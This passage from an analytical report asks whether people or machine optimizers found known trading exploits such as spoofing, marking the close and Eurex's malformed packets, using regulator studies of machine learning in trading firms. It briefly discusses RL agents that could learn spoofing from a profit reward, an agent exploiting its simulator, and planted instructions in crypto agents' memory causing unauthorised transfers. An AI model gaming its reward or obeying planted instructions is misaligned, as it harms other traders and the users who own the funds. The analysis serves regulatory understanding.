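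Athena designed the programs itself and called them Gravy, according to Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014), a law firm's newsletter. Each day, ten minutes before trading ended, Nasdaq began publishing the imbalance between buy and sell orders for the close, which every trader could see. Athena placed its orders after that. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC, FINRA Enforcement* (2014) reported that people at Athena described their effect on prices in internal emails as "owning the game".

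Those emails show that people at Athena knew what Gravy was doing to prices. They are weaker evidence that somebody planned it from the start, because a trader could use the same words after noticing an effect in the results. For instance, a firm might let a computer test different times for sending its orders and find that the last two seconds were the most profitable. Nobody has suggested that this happened at Athena, and deliberate copying seems more likely because marking the close was already a familiar offence. But the case is weaker evidence of a human origin than Park's testimony or Sarao's emails.

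### Malformed packets at Eurex

The dispute at Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange, concerns the exchange's network. *Insights into trading system dynamics*, a presentation from its parent company, Deutsche Börse, explains that some of the network's switches start to forward a message before all of it has arrived, so a message's place in line depends on when its first bytes reach the switch. A firm therefore has a reason to start sending an order before it knows whether it wants to trade, then complete or abandon it when the news arrives a moment later. Traders call this speculative triggering. Eurex permits it within limits, and in July 2020 it set aside a range of network addresses to which firms could send messages they no longer wanted, for the switch to discard.

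According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the Paris trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that some of its rivals went much further and sent millions of data fragments a second. Eurex limited each connection to 30,000 frames (complete units of Ethernet data) a second, and Mosaic says the fragments escaped this limit because they were incomplete. It puts the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre. Mosaic tried the tactic itself over ten sessions in April and May 2024, and says its orders for futures on Germany's Dax index arrived first 28 percent of the time, up from 7 percent.

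Eurex denies that anyone broke its rules. It argued that the bytes before a frame are not a frame and so do not count towards the limit. In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden dismissed Mosaic's case for lack of standing, without deciding who was right. Eurex has since told its members that from 20 April 2026 the same limit of 30,000 a second would apply to packets of every kind. In Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, market participants said that this would shut the technique down, while Eurex described it as an improvement to its monitoring and not a ban on speculative triggering. Elsewhere, the New York, Hong Kong and Cboe exchanges had clarified by February 2026 that they banned the corrupted form, Global Trading reported. The following month the SEC suspended Cboe's new rule while it considered whether to approve it, according to the SEC's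 *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

If Mosaic is right, this is a clear example of a gap between a rule and its purpose. The limit counted frames, presumably to restrain traffic, and somebody realised that traffic need not consist of frames. Neither side has identified who that was. An agent that could only buy, sell or cancel could not have found the gap, because it could not send half a message. A program that generated malformed messages and timed the results might have. Security testers use similar programs to look for software faults, and a trading firm's engineers could have done the same. They could also have worked it out from the definition of a frame in Eurex's access guide.

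### Where the ideas came from

| Exploit | Who had the idea | What prompted it | Who coded it | Evidence of the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide Not Slide | Trading Firm A, perhaps following other venues | Lost queue places and unexpected fees | Direct Edge | Findings in the SEC order, which the exchanges neither admitted nor denied |
| Gravy | Probably staff at Athena | Unclear; the orders followed Nasdaq's published imbalances | Athena | SEC findings and internal emails |
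| Flash Trader and Quote Trader | Michael Coscia | Watching the screen | Jeremiah Park | Testimony from both men, in Ripple |
| Sarao's spoofing program | Navinder Sarao, using a known trick | Unclear; perhaps his own manual trading | A programmer he instructed | Emails in the Department of Justice indictment |
| Malformed packets (disputed) | Unknown | Perhaps how Eurex's switches and limits worked | Unknown | None |

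Four of the five rows list a person or a firm in the second column, and there is no sign in any of the four that a program chose the exploit. People found these exploits and used computers to execute them. The record is not a fair sample of all exploits. If it were, this would be a reason to doubt the claim about searchers, but only a weak one because there are so few cases.

### Why prosecuted exploits have human authors

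US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so a prosecutor has to show that someone already planned to cancel the order when it went in. The easiest way to do that is to find a person who explained the plan to someone else.

Coscia's trial shows how much this helps. The prosecution had impressive statistics. On one of the two exchanges where he used the programs, he traded on only 0.5 percent of his large orders but about 52 percent of his small ones. His average displayed order was about 16 times the size of his average filled order, compared with roughly 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders. But Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that, during the appeal hearing, Judge Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intention.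 Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* advised clients that, because the court had also relied on other evidence, the decision might not show that statistics alone can support a criminal conviction.

If Coscia had trained a reinforcement learning agent on profit, and it had learned to trade in exactly the same way, the statistics would be identical. But Park could not testify about a decoy, because nobody would have asked for one. The program would not need to contain an instruction to cancel the large orders when someone began to fill them, because it might have learned that cancelling then tended to be profitable. Charging the trader with fraud instead would not remove the difficulty, since fraud also requires an intent to defraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* describes a later appeal in which one defendant argued that he had not realised spoofing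 was wrong. He lost, but a prosecutor would still have had to prove what he intended.

A machine's discovery could also be recorded as a person's. Suppose the trader in this example looked at the agent's orders after a month, understood what it was doing and let it continue. Prosecutors might then have good evidence of his intent, perhaps in an email to a colleague. The case would later look much like Sarao's, even though the trader only recognised the exploit after the agent had found it.

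Some tribunals require less proof. Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal, for example, ruled against Oasis World Trading, a firm with hundreds of traders in China who dealt on Canadian and Australian markets. Mondaq's *No Oasis For "direct Electronic Access" Clients* explains that the tribunal relied entirely on circumstantial evidence. It held that a regulator need not prove that a trader knew the orders were manipulative, if the trader ought to have known. Cases brought on that basis could in time reveal exploits that no one planned, although this one concerned human traders.

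The bias affects some rows more than others. The SEC could penalise Direct Edge without proving manipulative intent, because the offence was operating an exchange in ways its filed rules did not accurately describe. The Hide Not Slide case would therefore be better evidence than the spoofing cases are that people were behind exploits, but the trading firm requested that order type rather than finding an exploit.

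### What firms and whistleblowers can tell us

Most profitable strategies never reach a court. A firm that has found a gap has good reason to keep quiet, since competitors would copy the trade and the exchange might close the gap. The public tends to hear about an exploit when someone else loses money and works out why. Bodek complained after his profits fell, and Mosaic complained because it believed rivals were beating it to the front of the queue. An exploit that takes a tiny amount from each of a million traders may never produce a complaint.

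Even with excellent data, the victim of an exploit may learn very little about who or what devised it. HTG Capital Partners, a Chicago trading firm, sued over alleged spoofing in US Treasury futures and documented 6,960 episodes, according to MQL5's *High-Frequency Trading Lawsuit*. It sued "John Doe" defendants because it didn't know who they were, and it hoped the lawsuit would force the exchange to identify them. The trading data described the behaviour almost to the millisecond, but HTG couldn't tell from it which firm was responsible, let alone whether a person or a program had come up with the tactic.

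Whistleblowers can get closer, but they mostly report what people told them. Bodek could repeat a conversation with a sales director but could not inspect the programs of the firms that were beating him. If one of those firms had a system that had learned by experiment which order codes made money, his account would be the same. This biases the record towards stories in which one person asks for something and another agrees, because people can overhear and retell them.

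The firm itself may not know how an exploit was found either. Mondaq's *AI, MNPI, And The SEC*, on insider trading by firms that use AI, points out that modern models do not record which data influenced an output. Similarly, if a researcher chooses the inputs, a model picks out a pattern and a trader approves the result, the people involved might disagree about who found it unless someone kept a record at the time. In its settlement, the SEC required Direct Edge's exchanges to document "the source of and reason for a proposed order type". That should help to trace the origin of anything like Hide Not Slide in future, but it covers only the order types of two exchanges, not the strategies of the firms that trade there.

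### Why no one can put a figure on machine discoveries

As far as the documents show, machines could have found almost any share of all exploits without leaving a trace. If the four cases with a human origin are certain and only five exploits exist beyond those in the table, machines could have found all five and the Eurex technique, or six out of ten. If 95 others exist, machines could have found 96 out of 100. In both cases they could also have found none. The upper limit depends almost entirely on the number of unrecorded exploits, which nobody knows.

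These limits show only the range of shares consistent with the documents. There is no reason to think the true share is near the top of that range, and a lack of evidence for machine discoveries is not evidence that they were common. To estimate the share properly, someone would have to draw a fair sample of exploits, including secret ones, and establish the origin of each. Regulators could perhaps do this by inspecting the internal records of randomly chosen firms. A longer list of court cases would not help much, because every case would have passed through the same filters.

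The earlier likelihood calculation assumed that machine-found exploits were a third as likely as human ones to be recorded, and we can't estimate that figure from the filters either. The law on intent and the secrecy of firms give good reasons to expect a bias in that direction, at least for spoofing, but a tenth would be as easy to defend as a third. How often firms let a program choose its own strategy still matters more. If they hardly ever do, few machine discoveries can be missing from the record, however strong the bias. Court files contain little about this, but regulators that have asked firms how they build their programs, such as the AFM in the Netherlands, provide better evidence.

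## What machine learning does inside trading firms

In 2022 the AFM surveyed Dutch trading firms about what kind of intelligence their trading programs contained. It designed the survey with help from several firms and discussed the answers in interviews with the firms' specialists. The survey covered programs that decide what to trade and left out those that only break up a large order after someone else has decided to place it. Four major proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, took part, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*.

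At the trading firms, between 80 and 100 percent of the algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of the machine learning was supervised learning that predicted a price. Programmers had specified what the algorithms did with a prediction, such as sending, amending or cancelling an order. None of the firms used reinforcement learning (RL) in practice, although most thought it might become useful.

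The AFM warns that these findings do not represent HFT in general. The firms mainly did arbitrage or made markets (continuously offering both to buy and to sell) over extremely short periods, and other kinds of firm may build their programs differently. The study also relied on what the firms said. A firm is unlikely to tell its regulator that one of its programs has learned to spoof, but it has less reason to hide whether it uses regression or RL. The findings about methods are therefore more trustworthy than the study's other negative result, that the AFM had not come across an algorithm that had learned to manipulate the market.

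The answers also depended on the wording of the question. A firm might say that it did not use machine learning in its trading, then agree that its algorithms used a price or volatility estimate from a machine-learning model. Both answers could be honest, because the model is often separate from the trading program.

### Implicit and explicit machine learning

The AFM calls a trading algorithm *implicitly* machine-learning-based if a learned model supplies one of the values it uses, and *explicitly* so if the learned model largely decides what to do. Its example of the implicit kind is a very short program, simplified here:

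```
if price_will_rise(share):
    send_buy_order(share)
```

A firm can fill in `price_will_rise` in two ways. Experienced traders could agree on a rule, such as that a share will keep rising if it has gained more than 1 percent in ten seconds. Or the firm could train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, on 1,000 measurable inputs, called features. Only the trained version counts as machine learning, but the two lines above are the same in both.

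The order book at the start of this report shows how the trained version works. It had 600 shares waiting at the best buy price and 300 at the best sell price. A common feature is the imbalance, which is the buy quantity minus the sell quantity, divided by the total. Here it is 300/900, or about 0.33. Suppose that training on past data has produced this model (the weights are invented):

*score* = 0.1 + 1.2 × *imbalance*

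*probability of a rise* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

The score is 0.5 and the probability is 62 percent, so the program buys. If someone offers another 1,500 shares at the best sell price, the imbalance and the score both fall to −0.5, the probability falls to 38 percent, and the program does nothing.

Whatever weights training produces, the function returns only yes or no, and the program either buys or does not buy. Spoofing requires placing a large order on one side of the market, trading on the other side, and then canceling the large order. The two-line program cannot do this with any choice of weights, even if the model is given ten thousand features or replaced with a neural network.

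A market maker's program might post a bid when its model forecasts a price rise and cancel it when the forecast turns down, which could produce a lot of cancelled orders. But training scores the model only on the accuracy of its forecasts, so it would not make this pattern more common even if a cancelled bid happened to mislead another trader profitably.

The one partial exception is when a firm lets an automated optimizer tune the order sizes and the moment of cancellation for profit, as Maya's firm did with *x* and *n*. If the optimizer did this in the live market, where other traders react, it might settle on large orders and quick cancellations because they misled those traders. The programmer would have supplied all the pieces, but nobody would have intended the result. Tuning on recorded data would not have this effect, because recorded traders can't respond to the firm's orders.

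In the explicit kind of program, the model's output is the action itself:

```
state = read_order_book()
take_best_action(state)
```

The AFM's main example is a program trained by RL. If the program can place and cancel orders at several prices, it can take every step of spoofing, even though nobody has programmed those steps as a sequence. Because the reward is profit, training will reinforce the sequence if it is profitable. The AFM thought such an algorithm would probably learn to manipulate the market, a view based partly on discussions with academics. The firms agreed that the risk was substantial if someone applied RL naively. The AFM also cites a simulation in which a program discovered manipulation through a different method, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best-scoring candidates.

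### What a price forecast can discover

A supervised model can't produce a new kind of order behaviour, but many exploits don't require one. Maya's trade was an ordinary purchase and an ordinary sale. Suppose nobody at her firm had read the venue's manual, but the firm had trained a model to predict the small venue's price a few milliseconds ahead. If the main exchange's mid-price was one of the model's thousand features, training would give it a large weight, because the small venue was about to copy that price. The two-line program would then buy just after each jump in the main exchange's price, making Maya's trade even if nobody at the firm knew about the ten-millisecond delay.

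A similar delay exists in real markets. For *Material Signals*, MacKenzie (2018) interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of whom practised HFT, about the patterns of data that prompt their algorithms to trade. One of the less common patterns, which he calls stale midpoint matching, arises when trades happen at the midpoint of an out-of-date bid and ask. We can't tell from his list whether a person or a model first noticed this pattern, because the trade would look the same either way.

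A forecasting model might also learn to recognise a large investor. The AFM's 2026 report on AI in capital markets describes how a pension fund or similar institution leaves a trace when it buys shares gradually, and how an algorithm may learn to buy first, so that the institution pays more for the rest. This requires a forecast and a normal buy order. It is debatable whether this is an exploit, because anticipating demand is much of what traders do.

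What a model can discover by forecasting depends on its inputs. The firms in the 2022 study relied mainly on the quantity of orders in the book, the price trend, volatility and imbalance, in many variations, and did not use fundamentals such as a company's profits. Four such measures over ten time windows make 40 features, and multiplying those in pairs makes another 780, so a model with 820 features might be built from only four human ideas. Such a model could not learn that a one-letter order code keeps a trader's place in the queue, as Hide Not Slide did, because its inputs do not describe order codes.

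The AFM points out that a firm can use any feature that improves its price forecast, even if nobody understands why it does. The firms also updated their models' weights regularly, so a program could begin to exploit a new pattern without anyone rewriting its code. A firm could earn money from a gap for months while knowing only that a particular feature had become important.

The claim about searchers therefore has to be assessed separately for two kinds of exploit. At these four firms in 2022, machines appear to have done almost no unconstrained searching for exploits that require unusual sequences of orders. They may have searched extensively for exploits that only require buying at the right moment, but few people would have recognised what the machines found as exploits.

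Supervised models are also vulnerable to exploits. In the example above, 1,500 extra shares on offer were enough to stop the program buying, and a spoofer could have placed them. Coscia's decoys relied on the same weakness. The AFM thought that the danger grew with the number of features, because it becomes harder to notice someone distorting one of them. Firms also tend to use similar features, so one firm can guess what will move another's forecasts. The AFM's summary table lists this susceptibility as a risk it had encountered, but the AFM explains how models could be misled and does not report an actual attack.

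### How an early firm chose its signals

Automated Trading Desk (ATD), founded in Charleston, South Carolina, began trading in 1989 and was one of the first HFT firms. MacKenzie (2016), in *A Material Political Economy*, reconstructs ATD's methods from interviews with its co-founder David Whitcomb and three early employees, and from Whitcomb's letters to shareholders. Whitcomb, who taught finance, and the other founder, James Hawkes, had earlier tried to predict horse races with a weighted sum of factors such as the weight a horse carried and the jockey's record. Whitcomb wrote a similar equation to predict a share's price 30 seconds ahead.

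In the first version he guessed the weights. He also chose the inputs, which included the size of the best bid relative to the best ask, the recent trend in the share's price and, most importantly, the price of futures on the S&P 500 index in Chicago. A trader who expected the whole market to rise could buy one futures contract more quickly and cheaply than hundreds of different shares, so news usually moved the futures first. The futures price was such a good predictor that ATD's system had a mode that used no other input.

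The model could predict prices, but at first it lost money. In a test on the New York Stock Exchange in 1990, ATD traded 3.2 million shares and made 1.9 cents on each before a 3-cent commission. It became profitable after the bank that handled its orders agreed to charge it only the estimated cost of trading, in return for most of the profit.

By 1994 these profits had almost disappeared, and ATD turned to an exploit that other people had found. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES) handled orders of up to 1,000 shares, typically from retail customers. During the crash of 1987 many of Nasdaq's official market makers had stopped filling these orders. Under pressure from the SEC, Nasdaq's parent body then required them to fill the orders at the displayed price. Semi-professional traders, whom the market makers came to call "SOES bandits", realised that they could use the system too.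 If prices moved and a market maker was slow to change its quote, they could send an order at the old price, and the market maker had to fill it.

ATD's staff watched some of these traders work and asked them to explain their decisions. The traders had learned, for example, to sell when Goldman lowered its bid in a stock where it usually led, because the others tended to follow. ATD wrote a program that monitored several hundred stocks for such signs. It reacted faster than the traders it copied, and could make $250 on a single order for 1,000 shares.

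SOES banditry fits this report's definition of an exploit fairly well, since a rule meant to protect small investors let professionals profit from slow quotes. People found the exploit, and ATD's computers took over executing it. The evidence comes from interviews and private letters, so the difficulty of proving intent in court can't explain why it shows people devising the exploit. But interviews, like whistleblowers' accounts, favour conversations that people can remember.

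ATD later raised the number of inputs to about a hundred and built a new model that predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same, and estimated how certain that forecast was. The program could post an order and wait when certainty was normal, or pay more to trade immediately when it was high. The model's output helped select the type of order, but ATD's staff had written both types and decided how much certainty each required.

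By the time of MacKenzie's later study, HFT firms trading US shares commonly watched four kinds of signal: futures prices, changes in the order book, prices of the same share on other venues, and prices of related shares. He traces the first three to past conflicts over where and how Americans should trade. This gives some support to the claim about rules, because it suggests that much of the structure algorithms profit from exists because of how people organised the market. But his interviewees did not usually describe what they called their "secret sauce" in detail, so the list would probably omit a pattern that only one firm's model had picked up.

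### Do newer systems develop their own rules?

Sociological research on more recent firms seems to contradict the AFM's account, in which programmers hard-code a system's actions. *Machine learning and social action in markets*, by Christian Borch and Bo Hee Min (2022), draws on 213 interviews with market participants, 94 of them at firms that used machine learning, and on observations inside a firm that specialised in it. It distinguishes first-generation trading systems, which follow rules that people have defined, from second-generation systems, which "develop their trading rules independently".

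Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a rule. In the invented model above, the probability of a rise exceeds 50 percent whenever the imbalance is greater than about −0.083. Together with the programmer's line about buying, this amounts to a trading rule that nobody wrote, "buy if the imbalance is greater than −0.083". Borch and Min's claim that the system developed the rule is fair, and so is the AFM's claim that a person specified the action. In a footnote, the AFM accepts that one could regard the decision logic of the trained version as fundamentally different, because the forecast is so central to it, but it chooses the other description for its own purposes.

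According to ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, a popular article that cites these papers, people still design the models and select and clean the data, while the algorithms determine which shares to trade, when, and how many. Those choices could come from a fixed formula applied to a price forecast, such as buying the share with the largest predicted rise in proportion to the size of that rise, or from a system trained by RL. The article says that such systems could "in principle" teach themselves profitable conduct that is unethical or illegal, but it gives no example.

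Other descriptions of Borch's research make stronger claims. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* contrasts human-defined rules with "machine-generated strategies". The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which announces his book of the same name, says that firms now build models that "generate the strategies themselves". It calls them "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own. This sounds more like the explicit kind of machine learning, but a strategy, like a rule, could be either a learned forecast with a fixed response or a learned sequence of actions. These works also don't independently confirm each other, since both papers use 213 interviews and the book comes out of the same decade of fieldwork.

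The firms themselves may still differ. The AFM studied four Dutch companies in one year. Borch and Min's interviews covered many more people, and if some of them worked with RL, both accounts could be correct about the firms they describe. One could settle the question for any one firm by asking what its model outputs and what actions can follow. Asking whether the designers understand the model would not settle it, because a neural network can be impossible to explain and still only forecast whether a price will rise.

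| System | What people chose | What training chose | Exploits it could find by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitcomb's first model | Inputs, weights and actions | Nothing | None |
| Implicit example, trained version | Possible inputs and the action | Weights | Well-timed ordinary trades, such as buying at a stale price |
| Explicit example, with RL | Inputs, menu of actions and reward | Which action to take in each state | The same, and sequences of orders such as spoofing |

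### Why firms might keep the actions fixed

Schneier thought finance was probably the first place to look for hacks by AI systems. However, the AFM's 2022 study found firms that used a lot of machine learning but did not let it choose freely among actions. The AFM doesn't explain why, but its report and ATD's history suggest some reasons.

European rules require a trading firm to ensure that its algorithms do not behave "in an unintended manner", and to test them for this in a separate environment. The AFM observes that it may be impossible to tell how a machine-learning algorithm will trade without running it. A firm can give its regulator much better assurances about a program that can only send and cancel a few kinds of order than about one that chooses its own sequences.

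Mistakes are also expensive. In the 2000s an ATD programmer accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign, and a program that should have kept the firm's holdings close to zero repeatedly doubled them instead. A trader took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, and ATD lost $3 million in that time. The firm had removed the controls that would have caught the error to save time. An RL agent learns by making bad trades as well as good ones, so few firms would want to start training one in a live market.

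The alternative is a simulator, which has to be accurate. Whitcomb recalled that in 1989 ATD's simulator overstated the firm's trading profits by 200 percent. An agent trained in a poor simulator may find exploits that work only there, as the simulated robot did when it slid instead of walking.

These reasons help explain why people found every exploit on record, which is weak evidence about machines if machines did hardly any free searching. The exploits also predate the spread of second-generation algorithms, which ScienceNordic places in the mid-2010s. Hide Not Slide, Sarao's emails and Coscia's programs all date from between 2009 and 2011. We would therefore expect people to have found these exploits even if trained systems turn out to be very good at finding them.

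### Reinforcement learning and language models since 2022

The 2022 findings may no longer hold. Some of the firms said then that they might use RL in the near future, and the AFM expected that other parts of the industry were already using it. The AFM's April 2026 report doesn't say how many firms have since adopted RL, but it describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread" and says people usually still design the approvals and controls around it.

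The newer report's vocabulary makes it hard to infer much more. Its glossary defines a self-learning model as an algorithm that refines itself by taking actions and learning from feedback, which nearly defines RL. But the main text says that market makers use self-learning models to forecast prices and order flow, which is usually done with supervised learning, so it is unclear whether they already use RL. The AFM also cites its earlier study as showing that machine learning in algorithmic trading is "now widespread", although that study covered only four firms and warned against generalising from them.

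The 2026 report describes the risk of learned manipulation but does not document a real case. It says a self-learning algorithm "may discover" that buy orders can be profitable even when its goal is to sell, because they attract other buyers and raise the price. It illustrates this with the boat race. The report also describes a real market episode from April 2025, when a false post on X about a pause in US tariffs helped swing the S&P 500 from a 4.7 percent loss to a 3.4 percent gain within minutes. If trading programs contributed, as the AFM believes, they did so by reacting to false news, which is a different failure from learning to deceive other traders.

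The report discusses using language models to read text more than using them to devise strategies. Bloomberg, for example, provides AI summaries of companies' earnings calls. In a 2024 Mercer survey, 43 percent of investment managers said they used AI to bring unconventional data, such as news and satellite images, into their models. Such data let a forecasting model detect a wider range of patterns but don't change the actions available to a trading system.

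AI agents that trade cryptocurrency have more freedom to act. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted malicious instructions in the stored memory of these agents, and the agents could then make unauthorised transfers. This is evidence that the agents can execute transactions and that other people can exploit the agents, but not that the agents devise strategies. None of the AFM report's examples involves a language model proposing a way to trade.

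The AFM wants firms that use self-learning algorithms to meet minimum documentation standards, covering each version of a model, its retraining, changes to its objective and any human intervention. With these records, an investigator could check whether a suspicious pattern of orders first appeared after the model retrained or after a person changed what it was rewarded for. None of the cases in the trading record came with such a log.

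## Whether competition between firms is itself an optimizer

People devised the exploits whose origins we know, and at the four firms the AFM studied, people also decided what the programs could do. A defender of the argument from trading to AI could reply that this doesn't matter. Hundreds of firms try different strategies, the profitable ones grow, and the others shrink or close, without anyone deciding which. On this view, the optimizer is the market as a whole, and Maya only supplied one of the strategies it selects among.

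The reply depends on how much these economic theories of markets explain, though the economists who developed them were not making a point about AI.

### Selection by profit

Economists commonly assume that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a firm facing an uncertain future can't know which action will earn the most. He argued that economists can often predict which kinds of firm will prosper without assuming that firms have this knowledge. Firms that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had known which road to take.

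Alchian then added that firms also act deliberately, by copying whatever seems to have worked for others and by experimenting. He proposed imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) applies much the same scheme to trading strategies. Traders take strategies with them when they change jobs or start firms, and they modify old strategies to make new ones. Successful strategies spread, mostly because they are profitable but partly because of marketing and psychological appeal.

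A trader who leaves a firm and rebuilds its spoofing program elsewhere has copied it. If she raises the size of the decoy orders from 100 contracts to 150, she has produced a variant. If the larger decoys earn more and she reinvests the profit, her version trades a growing share of the money in the market, which is selection.

*The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) used evolution to reconcile the view that prices reflect all information rationally and at once with the view that fear and greed drive them. *High frequency trading from an evolutionary perspective* (Manahov, Hudson and Urquhart, 2019) tested Lo's idea with artificial traders. It summarises his premises: people pursue their own interests, make mistakes, learn and compete, and natural selection shapes the resulting mix of strategies. A strategy can therefore stop working and become profitable again when conditions change,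 so profit shows how well a strategy suits the present market, including its rules.

### How fast an exploit can spread

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat the money invested in a strategy as an ecologist treats the population of a species. In their model, a strategy with wealth *W* and return *r* has this much wealth in the next period:

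*W*<sub>next</sub> = (1 + *f* × *r*) × *W*

The number *f* describes how strongly capital follows profit. If *f* is 1, traders reinvest everything they earn and no outside money arrives. Dividing the equation for one strategy by the equation for another shows that the ratio of their capital is multiplied each period by

(1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 + *r*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose firms using an exploit start with 1 percent of all capital and earn 1 percent a day, while all other firms earn nothing. The ratio of their capital to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 a day. They hold half of all capital when 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, which takes about 462 trading days, or 22 months. After half that time they hold about 9 percent. Their share would grow at the same rate even if every other firm refused on principle to use the exploit.

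The result depends heavily on *f*. If outside investors add a dollar for every dollar of profit, *f* is 2 and the time falls to about 232 days. If the owners withdraw nine-tenths of the profits, *f* is 0.1 and the time rises to 18 years.

Such a market learns in a formal sense. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) deals with people who bet on whether an event will happen and stake more of their wealth the further their own estimate is from the market's. Suppose two bettors have $100 each, and the first thinks the event is 80 percent likely while the second thinks it is 40 percent likely. The market's probability is the average of their estimates weighted by wealth, which is 60 percent. If the event happens, the paper's formula multiplies each bettor's wealth by their own probability divided by the market's, so the first ends up with about $133, twice the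 second's $67.

That factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio, 80 percent divided by 40 percent, so the market has shifted money between the bettors exactly as a careful reasoner would shift belief between their opinions. But it has only divided the money among existing opinions. If the true probability is 95 percent and neither bettor changes their mind, the market's estimate can never rise above 80 percent.

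### Copying and limited capacity

Few exploits could keep earning 1 percent a day as more money went into them. Suppose the market's total capital is $1 billion, $10 million of it is in the exploit at the start, and the exploit earns $100,000 a day however much money is put into it. The return on the first day is still 1 percent, but the capital in the exploit would now take 9,800 trading days, or about 39 years, to match everyone else's.

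Traders also shrink an opportunity by using it, because their buying raises the price they pay. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Farmer, then at the trading firm Prediction Company, works out this effect for a simple price pattern. The return falls linearly as more capital goes into the strategy, so total profit rises, peaks and then declines. He compares the peak to the carrying capacity of a habitat. If the return reaches zero when the strategy has 10 percent of all capital, profit is greatest at 5 percent. A single firm that understands this stops there, leaving the pattern at half its original size, while a firm that reinvests without accounting for the effect continues until the pattern and the profit are gone.

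If rivals copy the strategy and each of the *N* firms maximizes its own profit, 1/(*N* + 1) of the pattern remains. (Farmer prints 1/*N*, but his formula for each firm's capital gives 1/(*N* + 1), which agrees with his result for one firm.) With nine firms, a tenth of the pattern remains, and their combined profit is 36 percent of what one firm would have made.

Copying can also be much faster than reinvestment. If rivals adopted an exploit fast enough to double the capital behind it every month, its share of total capital would rise from 1 percent to half in under six months. A successful exploit may therefore spread quickly and then become unprofitable, even if the rules don't change.

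Some exploits also need victims, so a program can be very profitable when it controls 1 percent of the market's capital and useless when it controls 50 percent. Coscia's decoys worked because other traders reacted to the order book, and if half of all capital were in spoofing, there would be far fewer traders to mislead. In a model by Scholl and his co-authors, a strategy's return depends heavily on how much money the other strategies have, and one strategy can live off another as a predator lives off its prey.

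### Market selection and gradient training

Gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, also improves a score without anyone choosing each change. The procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that helps. It differs from competition between firms in several ways:

| | Competition between firms | Gradient training |
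|---|---|---|
| New variants | People's ideas, copies and copying errors | Small changes to the current weights; in RL, also actions tried at random |
| Number of trials | Limited by the number of firms and the time it takes to tell profit from luck | Often millions, using recorded data or a simulator |
| Credit | One profit figure for a whole strategy or firm | A separate correction for each weight |
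| Foresight | People can plan through steps that lose money | The procedure follows immediate improvement, although the trained system may learn to plan |
| Fear of punishment | People may reject an idea because of fines or prison | None, unless designers include penalties in the score |

The earlier forecasting model, in which *score* = 0.1 + 1.2 × *imbalance*, gives a simple example of how credit is assigned. With an imbalance of 0.33, it gave a 62 percent chance of a price rise. Suppose the price did not rise, so the error was 0.62. One common form of the procedure subtracts a small multiple of the error from the constant, and the same multiple of the error times the imbalance, 0.62 × 0.33, from the weight on imbalance. If the multiple is 0.1, the constant falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the weight from 1.2 to 1.18. In a model with a million weights, one example would give a correction for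 each weight.

If Maya's firm makes $5,000 in a day, her colleagues have to work out whether the trigger, the order size or luck was responsible, because the figure doesn't show it. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between. The reward may arrive only after a long series of actions, so the training procedure has to spread credit across all of them, and it can take many repetitions to identify the ones that mattered.

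Luck also limits how much each trial shows about a strategy's quality. Farmer measures a strategy by its average annual return divided by the standard deviation of that return. A ratio of 1 is generally considered good, but distinguishing such a strategy from luck at two standard deviations takes about four years of trading. Scholl and colleagues calculate that confirming an improvement of 0.1 in this ratio would take about 400 years. In their simulations, the strategies' shares of wealth were often more than 20 percent away from the efficient balance even after 200 years.

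For a large, steady exploit that earns 1 percent a day with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the same formula gives only four trading days. Competition should therefore spread a reliable exploit quickly, but it barely distinguishes a slightly better forecasting method from a slightly worse one.

Survival is poor evidence of skill when the advantage is small. If someone tests twenty worthless strategies, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one will look good at two standard deviations. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

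Punishment has little effect on selection if it comes late. In the 1-percent-a-day example, a fine that took half of the exploit's capital would set it back by only 70 trading days. Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide in 2009 and paid its penalty in 2015. But people can anticipate a fine and decide not to try an exploit, so competition acts only on the strategies that firms were willing to try. A simulated fine could similarly discourage an RL agent, but only from behaviour that the simulator detects.

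Foresight also lets people reach strategies that gradual improvement would miss. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may first have to go down to reach the top of the mound. Trading Firm A showed this kind of foresight when it spent months pressing Direct Edge for its order type before the order type could earn it any money.

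### Finding an exploit and spreading it

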